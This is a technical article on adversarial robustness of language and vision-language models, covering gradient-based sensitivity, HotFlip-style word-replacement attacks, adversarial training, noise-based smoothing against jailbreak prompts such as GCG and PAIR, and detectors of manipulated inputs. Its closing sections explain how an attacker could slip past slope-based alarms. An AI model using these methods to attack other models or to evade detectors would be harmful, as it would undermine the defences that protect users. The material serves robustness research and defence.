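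In a vision-language model, the adversary changes pixels, and the image encoder turns that into a change in the embeddings. The adversary can therefore make only the embedding changes that the encoder can produce. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from pixels to a late hidden state is the sum, over image positions t, of J_t times the derivative of the encoder's output at t with respect to the pixels.

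Computing this Jacobian requires the model's weights, although anyone can upload an image. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary with full access to the model and a fixed text prompt. They tested Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 with caps between 0.002 and 0.005 on the change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The lowest cap is smaller than one step, so no altered image file could stay within it, and the adversary would have to pass the altered values directly to the model, unless the software resizes images first.

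### The worst first-order change

Let M be a single output number, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and let g be its gradient with respect to the inputs that the adversary controls. The first-order prediction for a change δ is

g·δ = ‖g‖‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Under a Euclidean bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest predicted change is ε‖g‖, which occurs when δ points along g.

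A per-coordinate bound instead limits every entry of δ to between −ε and ε. Entry k then contributes at most ε|g_k|, and the entries don't constrain each other, so the largest predicted change is

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_n|)

Mathematicians call the sum of absolute entries the dual norm of the largest absolute entry. The Euclidean length is its own dual.

For g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the largest predicted change is 0.5 under the Euclidean bound and 0.7 under the per-coordinate bound. The second is larger because the per-coordinate bound also permits longer input changes, up to ε√2 in two dimensions and ε√n in n dimensions.

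When an adversary can change several embeddings, the worst predicted change in M depends on whether the size limit applies to the combined change or to each embedding separately. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the gradient of M with respect to each embedding has length 1. The worst predicted change in M is 10ε if the combined change can have length up to ε, and 100ε if each embedding can move by up to ε.

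If the Euclidean norm of the input change is at most ε, the largest first-order change in the whole hidden state is ε times the largest singular value of the Jacobian. There is no comparably simple formula when each input coordinate is bounded separately, because the best sign for each coordinate's change depends on the signs of the others.

The gradient also gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. If "Mary" leads by 3 and g has length 6, the lead should disappear after a step of length 0.5.

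### The linear account of adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial images to networks behaving almost linearly. On this account, a small change to one pixel has a tiny effect on the output, but an adversary can choose the changes so that all their effects move the output in the same direction, and the sum of these effects grows with the number of pixels.

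Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, where every weight has size 1/√n, so that w has length 1 for any n. Changing every input by 0.01 then affects the score as follows.

| Inputs n | All effects aligned | Typical effect with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 150,528 | 3.9 | 0.01 |

The last two rows match the number of pixel values in CIFAR images and standard ImageNet inputs. The arithmetic explains why random noise can be harmless when an equally faint pattern is not. But the worst effect grows with n because the bound applies to each coordinate, which permits changes of greater Euclidean length as n increases. Under a Euclidean bound of 0.01, the worst effect would be 0.01 in every row.

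Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues list several other explanations, including the shape of decision boundaries and networks' tendency to learn features that predict the label well but change easily. They also cite evidence that networks are linear only locally. Some of these explanations are compatible with the linear one, because it explains why small changes add up under a given gradient but not why training produces such a gradient.

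Results from Yudin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the linear account explains. Their unmodified image transformer classified 91% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, accuracy fell to 47% in a test that used only the gradient at the original image, and to 2% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. If there were two classes and the logits were linear over the permitted region, the gradient test would find every failure, but it found only about half of those AutoAttack found. With 100 classes the comparison isn't exact, since the gradient of the loss mixes the effects on many logits, but the gap is large enough to suggest that curvature matters even for changes this small.

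Salvatore and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on dimension. They started from random noise and adjusted each sample until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over, using the ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along perpendicular directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any image. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional sets were associated with higher robust accuracy and lay further from other images, as they had predicted.

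The correlation doesn't show whether a high dimension count causes fragility or results from it. Random noise already spreads evenly over all dimensions. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the adjusted samples will still spread over nearly all dimensions, so fragility could produce the high count. In the image-text model CLIP, a meaningless string of letters produced sets of nearly the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", as we would expect if the count mainly reflected the starting noise.

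Their geometric toy model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. As the dimension of an ellipsoid rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then about 7, still four times the longest change that the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value permits.

### Fort's measurements just after the embedding layer

Fort's 2023 study applied the idea of dimension to language models. Fort added an optimised vector to the embeddings of the first a tokens of a prompt and measured t, the number of subsequent tokens that this could dictate exactly in half of all trials. Prompts and target texts were random tokens. In eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the results followed

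t = κ·f·a/n

where f is the fraction of each embedding's entries that could change, n is the number of different prompts on which the same change had to work, each with its own target text, and κ is a constant for each model.

Fort then compared the number of bits under the adversary's control with the number of output bits they determined. An embedding of d numbers at 16 bits each holds 16d bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size V carries log₂V bits, so the number of input bits per output bit is

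χ = 16d / (κ log₂V)

For Pythia-70M, this is 16 × 512 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7.

| Model | Embedding size d | Tokens controlled per embedding κ | Input bits per output bit χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

Fort emphasises how little χ varies within the Pythia family, but it varies more across families, and the largest Pythia model gave less control than the second largest. In Pythia-70M, inserting up to 100 random tokens between the altered embeddings and the output made no visible difference, and with 2,000, one embedding still controlled about 8 tokens.

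None of these changes had a size limit, and Fort lists size-limited changes as future work. The study therefore measures how much an input vector can control, not how sensitive a model is near an ordinary embedding. All of these results could hold even if the Jacobian were small at every word's embedding.

The closest later measurement is in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), though the paper doesn't present it as a test of Fort's relation. A single input vector could encode a sequence of random words up to 139 tokens long in Pythia-1.4B and 316 in Llama-3.2-1B. Both models have d = 2,048, so dimension alone doesn't determine how many tokens fit.

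Within a model family, the proportionality holds well. The 16d bits of a vector are 14.4 to 14.5 times the information that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from it for three Llama models with embedding sizes from 2,048 to 4,096, and 25 to 30 times for three Pythia models. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as in Fort's relation. In Llama-3.2-1B, sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens, fourteen times as many as one vector.

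*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) also reports that vectors trained to produce the same text from different random starts often end up far apart. A defence that blocked the region around one such vector could therefore miss others that have the same effect.

### From a small Jacobian to a robust model

It is tempting to conclude from a small Jacobian at an input that no small change can fool the model there. Integrating the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ shows what the conclusion requires:

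M(x + δ) = M(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇M(x + sδ)·δ ds

If M is the lead of the correct answer, no change of length up to ε can reverse the answer as long as

M(x) > ε × (largest ‖∇M‖ anywhere within distance ε of x)

The Jacobian at x gives only one of the gradients in this maximum. The lead also matters, since a model with a small gradient is still easy to fool if its top two answers are nearly tied. The inequality covers only changes inside the stated region, so it gives no protection against an adversary who can make larger changes or edit other parts of the prompt.

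Suppose the lead is M(x) = 3 − 6·sigmoid(20(x − 0.5)) for a single input x, and the original input is x = 0. The lead there is almost exactly 3, and the slope is only −0.005.

| Basis of the calculation | Distance from x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Boundary predicted from the slope at x = 0 | 550 |
| True boundary | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed safe, using the steepest slope anywhere | 0.1 |
| Guaranteed safe, using the steepest slope within that distance | 0.37 |

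The slope at the input overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of 1,100, because the function is saturated. The other two calculations are too cautious but safe. Real hidden states have plateaus of a similar shape, at least for the larger steps described earlier.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial inputs even though such inputs still exist. Multiplying every logit by 100 is an extreme example. If "Mary" led "John" by 3, the lead becomes 300, and the probability of "John" falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient of Mary's log-probability is then exactly zero. The model still gives the same answer as before to every input, so it is exactly as vulnerable, but a test that relies on this gradient would find no failures and make the model look extremely robust.

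The gradient of the logit difference doesn't vanish in this case (it becomes 100 times larger), which is a reason to measure logits as well as probabilities. Other kinds of masking, such as saturated attention inside the network, can shrink the logit gradients too. One warning sign of masking is that a test finds fewer failures when it permits larger changes, which a complete search could never do because the larger region contains the smaller one. Another is that a method without gradients finds failures where gradient-based methods find none.

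### Guarantees over a whole region

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the gradient throughout the permitted region. The simplest way to get one is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the product is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. For a lead of 3, and leaving out the final conversion to logits, this guarantees safety only up to a distance of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, not far above the size at which 32-bit rounding erases a change completely. Farid's measurements on the Pythia models showed that one layer's most amplified direction rarely matches the next layer's, so the true limit may be far lower than the product.

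Interval bound propagation tracks a range for each number instead, but its bounds can also become extremely loose. Suppose two inputs can each vary between −ε and ε, and each layer just rotates the pair by 45°. After one layer, each number can reach √2·ε. The method records these two ranges but not which combinations can occur, so the next layer's ranges grow by √2 again. After 32 layers, the bound is 65,536ε, although the pair has actually made four full turns and each number is back between −ε and ε. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that these methods also require changes to the model's structure, which makes them hard to apply to pre-trained models.

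Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, so it needs no layer-by-layer bounds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the classifier returns its top class with probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, that distance is 2.33σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 64σ, so the model must answer correctly under random changes about 27 times as long as the adversarial changes covered by the guarantee.

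The proof covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original model. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) also object in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing takes many runs per prompt, applies mainly to classification, and depends on the model's accuracy on noisy inputs.

They derive a cheaper guarantee, but only for random changes. Let each of n inputs change independently by at most c, and let γ be the Lipschitz constant of one output number. For a set of m inputs, with probability at least 1 − φ, that output changes by no more than

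C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

where C is a limit on the average shift that the noise causes. With n = 4,096, m = 100 and φ = 0.05, the second term is 261cγ. If γ refers to Euclidean distance, this isn't much of a guarantee, because the definition of γ already limits every change, random or adversarial, to cγ√n = 64cγ.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small Lipschitz constant cannot by itself ensure robustness when C is large. This doesn't follow on the Euclidean reading, because the average shift cannot exceed 64cγ either. Their focus on the average shift is still useful, because the first-order prediction is zero for noise that averages to zero, so any remaining shift is a direct sign of nonlinearity.

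### Training and smoothing as defences

Adversarial training tries to move the boundary away from the training data. On embeddings, it chooses the model's weights θ to minimise

Σ_i max L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i), subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss and y_i the correct answer for input x_i. For small ε, the worst loss is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖, so to first order this is the same as penalising the gradient. The two differ for larger ε, where the search for the worst change can find failures that the gradient at x_i misses.

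Training a text model against small changes to its embeddings only partly protects it against attacks that change the text itself. In experiments on sentiment analysis, Altinisik and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings mainly improved accuracy on ordinary unseen text, while training on altered text gave better robustness. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared perturbing the embeddings with perturbing a hidden state in the third layer of a 24-layer text classifier. Perturbing the hidden state worked better, but only by about 1% on a measure combining ordinary accuracy with robustness to human-written attacks. They also found that training an image model against small pixel changes often made it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

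Yudin and colleagues ran a more direct test by penalising the softmax's gain. One version penalised the estimated largest gain, and another penalised the ratio between that gain and a smaller one. The results below are for CIFAR-100, with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Training | Unchanged images | Gradient at original image only | Four gradient steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.1% | 46.6% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
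| Penalty on largest gain | 88.8% | 48.3% | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| Penalty on ratio of gains | 91.1% | 48.9% | 30.3% | 2.5% |

The whole model's largest gain fell considerably, but accuracy under the strongest attack improved by at most 1.5 percentage points. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the best version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to 12.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.0% to 96.4%.

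One likely reason for the small benefit is that Yudin and colleagues measured the gain at the test images, not over the region around them. Penalizing the largest gain may increase the difference between the two measurements. For example, keeping the softmax's estimated gain below 0.05 forces the largest attention weight to be either below about 0.05 or above about 0.95. In both cases, a small change in the scores barely changes attention, but a larger one can still redirect it, as the earlier examples of saturated and evenly spread attention show.

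Noise can also serve as a defence without any retraining. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) added random noise to ten copies of the user's embeddings and chose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies. The noise is meant to disrupt a finely tuned attack while preserving the meaning of the prompt. They tested the defence on Vicuna-13B with three sets of jailbreak prompts, which are intended to make a model produce harmful text. The table below covers the sets from GCG, a method that optimises a string of tokens, and PAIR, in which a second language model writes the prompts. The third set came from a method based on random search. AlpacaEval and IFEval measure how well the model still follows harmless instructions.

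| Noise level σ | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 84% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.4 | not given | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.8 | 9% | not given | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly replaces characters, reduced GCG's success to 7%, but its scores on harmless instructions were only 27.8% and 24%. The embedding noise therefore harms performance on such instructions less, though losing a third of the IFEval score at σ = 0.8 is a large sacrifice for the protection gained. PAIR's prompts stay close in meaning to the original harmful request, which may be why noise that preserves meaning stops fewer of them.

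The noise in this table moves each embedding only along its own direction, so it lengthens, shortens or reverses the vector. In models like Vicuna, normalisation removes changes in length before the first attention block. Noise that doesn't reverse the embedding therefore has an effect only later, by changing the embedding's size relative to the updates that the layers add.

These results are not a guarantee, because noise along one direction cannot certify anything about the thousands of others. Even with Gaussian noise in every direction, ten unanimous votes would show with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.74, which certifies a distance of about 0.65σ for a single token. The jailbreak prompts also came from a public collection and were not adapted to this defence, so an adversary who knows about the noise could succeed more often.

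## Replacing words and flagging suspicious inputs

Someone who can edit only the text of a prompt cannot make arbitrarily small changes to the input embeddings. Replacing a token moves its embedding from one fixed row of the embedding matrix to another, so the two tokens determine the size of the change. The Jacobian still gives a first-order prediction of the effect, but the new embedding may lie far outside the range where the linear approximation is accurate.

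### A score for every possible replacement

Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the embedding at one position. The first-order prediction of how much a replacement changes the loss is

score = g·(e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018) introduced the score in *HotFlip*, an attack on text classifiers. They represent a token as a long vector with a 1 at its own vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else, so a replacement moves the 1 to another entry. The gradient with respect to this vector has the value e_v·g at entry v, and the score is the difference between two of its entries.

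The score is attractive because it takes little compute. A 100-token text in GPT-2 has about 5 million possible single-token replacements, and testing each one directly would take 5 million runs. One backward pass gives g at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix then scores all 5 million replacements with less compute than one more run.

The score ignores curvature, so it can get the sign of the loss change wrong. Suppose it predicts that a replacement will change the loss by −0.8, but the second-order term for the same step is +1.2. If higher-order terms are negligible, the true change is +0.4. Computing the loss at points along the straight line between the two embeddings shows where the linear prediction departs from the true loss.

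| Share of the way to the new word | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 25% | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.60 | +0.08 |
| 100% | −0.80 | +0.40 |

The sign is correct for the first two thirds of the way. An adversary who can supply any vector could stop a third of the way, where the loss is lowest, but only the last row corresponds to a word.

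### Shortlisting, ranking and predicting

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Suppose someone wants to raise the loss and has four candidate words:

| Candidate | Score | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The score works well for making a shortlist, because its top three candidates include the best word, B, and running the model once on each would identify it. But the score ranks the candidates incorrectly, putting A first. Its estimates of the effect's size are even worse, too large by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.5. The ranking is wrong because this factor differs from word to word.

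Such differences should arise systematically, because the score equals the length of g times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between them. Among words in equally favourable directions, the most distant one therefore scores highest, and the linear prediction is usually least reliable for that word.

Chan and colleagues used the score in a robustness audit of four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia text. They picked positions at random and took the 50 replacements with the highest scores at each. They ran the model on every replacement and kept the one that raised the loss most, or the original token if none raised it. For comparison, they put random tokens at the positions the attack had changed.

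| Model | Loss with 5% of positions attacked | Random tokens | Loss with 30% of positions attacked | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The attack did more damage than random tokens in all six models at both rates. However, it combines the gradient score with direct testing, and a second experiment suggests that much of the extra damage comes from the testing. Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist on GPT-2 at the 30% rate. The loss was 8.91 when they took only the top-scored token and 11.65 when they tested the top 100. Random tokens had given 8.52, so taking the top-scored token did only slightly more damage than choosing at random.

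That comparison is slightly unfair to the score, because the run with one candidate kept the original token whenever the top-scored replacement lowered the loss, so it may have made fewer changes. The loss also appears to cover the altered text, so the model must predict each replacement from the words before it, an effect that the gradient at the embedding doesn't include. With half of all tokens replaced at random, GPT-2's loss was 10.2, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing over its vocabulary, which would be hard to explain if the loss counted only the original words.

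The experiment is good evidence that the score ranks replacements poorly, since the most damaging of the top 100 was often not ranked first. It is weaker evidence that the score makes good shortlists, because testing 50 random tokens and keeping the most damaging one would also beat a single random token. Chan and colleagues did not run that comparison or report how closely individual scores matched the true changes in loss.

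The most closely related measurements of effect size are Zhang and Wang's, for whole residual-stream states. The linear estimate had a median error of more than 40% in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M. Most of those states came from layers after the input, so the estimate is probably no more accurate from the input embedding, where the change still has to pass through every layer.

### Perturbations aimed at real words

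One way to address the gap between vectors and words is to allow only perturbations that point towards a word. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, to improve adversarial training on the embeddings of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. An unrestricted perturbation usually doesn't point towards any word. When they looked for the word that best matched its direction, they got replacements such as "UNFORTUNETELY" for "practise".

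For a word with embedding w, they define a direction of length 1 towards every other word k:

d_k = (w_k − w) / ‖w_k − w‖

The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, r = Σ α_k d_k. For a given total size, the weights that raise the loss most are, to first order, proportional to g·d_k, which is the HotFlip score divided by the distance to the word. To save computation, they used only the ten nearest words at each position.

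The table gives error rates on ordinary test texts. IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes contain film reviews, Elec contains product reviews, and DBpedia contains encyclopaedia entries to be sorted into categories.

| Perturbation in training | IMDB | Elec | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.05% | 6.24% | 17.36% | 0.94% |
| Any direction | 6.12% | 5.94% | 15.84% | 0.92% |
| Towards nearby words | 6.08% | 5.58% | 14.24% | 0.99% |

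The restriction did little harm to accuracy and often improved it, although Sato and colleagues had expected it to weaken training. It also made the perturbations interpretable. In a positive review, the strongest direction pointed from "better" to "worse", and in a grammar task, one direction pointed from the misused word "practise" to the correct "play".

These gains are not evidence that the perturbations imitate word replacements, because most of the benefit came from mixtures of directions, and a mixture generally doesn't lead to any word. A variant that moved each embedding only towards the single best word had an error rate of 6.64% on IMDB, hardly better than the 6.74% for random perturbations.

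To turn a perturbation back into text, Sato and colleagues took the direction with the largest weight and replaced the word completely. This sometimes worked. For example, changing "this" to "that" in "this sorry movie" made a classifier label a scathing review as positive. They present such cases as typical examples but give no overall success rate.

The method does not optimise for replacing the word completely, because it divides by the distance to the new word and so discards how far away that word is. Suppose word A is 1 unit away with a slope of 0.5 towards it, and word B is 4 units away with a slope of 0.4. Let the second derivative be −0.2 in both directions.

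| Word | Distance | Slope | First-order score | Second-order term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

A small step towards B raises the loss, but the whole replacement has no effect. The HotFlip score ranks B far above A. Sato and colleagues' weights rank A higher, which is the better choice here, but they would also do so if there were no curvature and B raised the loss by 1.6. Neither method can distinguish these cases without a second derivative or a run of the model. Considering only the ten nearest words limits the problem by excluding the longest jumps.

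### When several words change

Changing two words adds a source of error that has nothing to do with the accuracy of each single-word score. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two embedding changes, the second-order expansion of the loss contains the term

δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

where H₁₂ holds the second derivatives that involve both positions. This term is zero when only one word changes, so no test of single replacements can reveal it. Attention is an obvious source of such interactions, because the weight that one token receives depends on the scores of the others.

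Consider a classifier that gives these scores for how positive a review is:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| not bad | +1 |
| very bad | −3 |
| not good | −2 |
| very good | +3 |

Changing the first word of "not bad" lowers the score by 4, and changing the second lowers it by 3. Both single-word effects are exact, but adding them predicts a fall of 7, while making both changes raises the score by 2.

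Testing all combinations is impossible for long texts, since ten positions with 50 candidates each give about 10¹⁷ combinations. Chan and colleagues instead tested each replacement on the text with the earlier replacements already made. Such a search can still miss replacements that help only when made together. For example, a search for a higher-scoring version of "not bad" would reject both "very bad" and "not good", so it would never reach "very good".

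A single Hessian-vector product, Hδ₁, is enough to compute the second-order interaction between a chosen first replacement and every candidate at every other position, because each interaction is the dot product of Hδ₁ with the candidate's embedding change, δ₂. The result is still a local estimate, and it can be as wrong for a long step as any other second-order term.

Chan and colleagues' averages suggest that the effects of random replacements overlap. Replacing 5% of GPT-2's tokens at random raised the loss by 0.89, replacing 30% raised it by 4.65, and replacing 50% by 6.32. If the effects added up, the last two figures would be about 5.3 and 8.9. But some pairs of replacements could still strengthen each other's effects, and an adversary would look for those pairs.

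### Detecting damaged text

The same derivatives might help a defender detect inputs that cause a model to make errors, if those inputs are unusually sensitive or lie in unusually curved regions. The defender sees only the text that arrives, so a usable detector cannot compare it with a clean original. Garg and Beck found that the linear prediction fails more badly on damaged prompts that the model gets wrong, but their test cannot be used for detection because it starts from the clean prompt's hidden state.

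To flag prompts likely to fail, Garg and Beck used a simpler method, a logistic regression trained to predict failure from the first layer's hidden state at the last position of the damaged prompt. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80 in each of five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and using other early layers barely improved it.

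When the alarm flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, it caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, and between 58% and 77% of the flagged prompts were real failures. The second range is high partly because failures were common in the test, where the reported figures imply a failure rate between 17% and 47%. On average, the alarm found failures 2.6 times as often as random flagging would. If the failure rate were 2%, the same advantage would make about 5% of the flags correct, and doubling it would make about 10% correct.

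The alarm may also partly measure how damaged a prompt is. Garg and Beck trained it on a mixture of light and heavy damage, and heavier damage causes more failures. Other probes told damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. Severity is still a good signal for deciding which prompts need a second look. But the alarm uses the hidden state directly, not a derivative, so its success is not evidence that sensitivity or curvature is a useful warning sign.

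### Detecting wrong answers

Liew and colleagues do use derivatives, in order to find factual errors that a model repeats with confidence. They hypothesise that well-supported facts lie in flat regions of the loss and memorised errors in sharp ones. Their method first lets the model answer a question and uses a separate program to pick out the key name in the answer. It then computes the gradient of the loss on that name twice, once with the original input embeddings (g) and once with random noise added to them (g′). The risk score is

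S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where cos is the cosine similarity. The gradients are with respect to the weights of the last layer, not the embeddings, so S measures how input noise changes the slope in weight space. It doesn't measure the gain of the Jacobian from the input.

They compared S with six other detectors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets, and S had the highest AUC in all 12 combinations. For a harder test, they kept only the questions on which five sampled answers agreed, which removes most cases where the model is visibly uncertain.

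| Model and questions | AUC of S | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The lead is large on SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages, and between 0.005 and 0.027 elsewhere. Changing the noise level sometimes shifts the score by more than these leads. Liew and colleagues describe the score as stable to within 2% over noise levels from 0.001 to 1, but their results on the full SQuAD set with Llama-2 range from 0.692 to 0.798. Their main comparison used a noise level of 0.1, which gave the lowest of those scores, so they did not pick the best level.

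It is less clear that curvature explains the success. In favour of that explanation, S correlated strongly (r = 0.855) with the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which was on average 2.5 times as large for confident errors as for facts. But the theoretical argument assumes that the gradient on the original input is zero, which would make S zero for every answer. In practice, ‖g‖ is larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability, so S also reflects ordinary uncertainty. S also works about equally well with noise a thousand times stronger, so it is unlikely to depend only on local curvature.

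Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised them in the same way as its errors. The method also needs the model's weights and an answer that contains an identifiable name.

Low sensitivity is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. *Beyond Confidence* defines a stability radius for the final hidden state as a chosen tolerance divided by the overall size of the derivative of the next-word probabilities. If o_i is the probability of word i, w_i its row of the unembedding matrix and μ the average of these rows weighted by probability, the squared size of that derivative is

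Σ o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

With rows that are perpendicular and of length 1, the formula gives the following sizes.

| Next-word prediction | Size of derivative |
|---|---|
| Two words at 50% each | 0.50 |
| Two words at 95.3% and 4.7% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 words at 0.1% each | 0.03 |

By this measure, a prediction spread evenly over 1,000 words is more stable than one that gives a single word a probability of 95.3%. The derivative also approaches zero as one word's probability approaches 100%, so a small derivative can mean either near-certainty or great uncertainty. On 309 varied prompts, the stability radius mostly reflected uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.95 with the number of words that shared the probability. The radius mainly reflected the top word's lead only on prompts that the model answered with high confidence, and its correlation with that lead was 0.62.

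### Detecting deliberate manipulation

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compared gradients on ordinary texts and on versions altered by attacks that roughly preserve the meaning but make a classifier more likely to err. For each layer of several LLaMA-2 models, they multiplied the activation by the gradient of the loss, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the activation. They then recorded how much the size of this product differed between the two versions. The difference was largest in the embedding layer for all three tasks: judging sentiment, recognising duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence implies another.

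This isn't a detector, because it needs both versions of the text. Asante and colleagues also took the absolute difference, which hides whether manipulation makes the product larger or smaller, so their result doesn't provide a threshold for a single text. They wanted to decide which layers to protect when compressing a model.

Any derivative-based detector also has to outperform the plain loss on the input text, which requires no backward pass. In Chan and colleagues' audit, attacking 5% of GPT-2's tokens raised the average loss from 3.92 to 5.38, an increase of nearly four times the standard deviation among clean texts. That increase is easy to notice, but the attack was designed to raise this loss. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms raised it only to 4.21, well within the normal variation. A gradient-based detector would be most useful for manipulations like synonym replacement.

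An adversary who knows about such an alarm can also look for an input that doesn't trigger it. The earlier example, where the correct answer's lead is 3 − 6·sigmoid(20(x − 0.5)), shows why this might be easy.

| Input x | Lead of the correct answer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −0.005 |
| 0.51 | −0.3 | −30 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −0.005 |

An attack that stops as soon as the answer flips ends near x = 0.5, where the slope is about 5,500 times its original value, so an alarm triggered by large slopes would catch it. If it continues to x = 1, the slope returns to its original value and the wrong answer is more confident. The second derivative doesn't help, because it has the same size at x = 0 and x = 1. Gradient masking could hide the manipulation in the same way.

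A detector that adds noise large enough to reach the boundary would flag the input at x = 1, but it would flag the original at x = 0 equally often. Word replacements make the problem worse, because a single replacement can move the hidden state well past the boundary without producing an input close to it.

Having many possible replacements helps the adversary too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of successful manipulations, and an adversary who can compute its score has found 50 that work. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Real misses are probably correlated, which would improve the defender's odds. Liew and colleagues tested their detector on benchmark questions, and Garg and Beck tested theirs on random damage, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often either detector would miss an input chosen to evade it.
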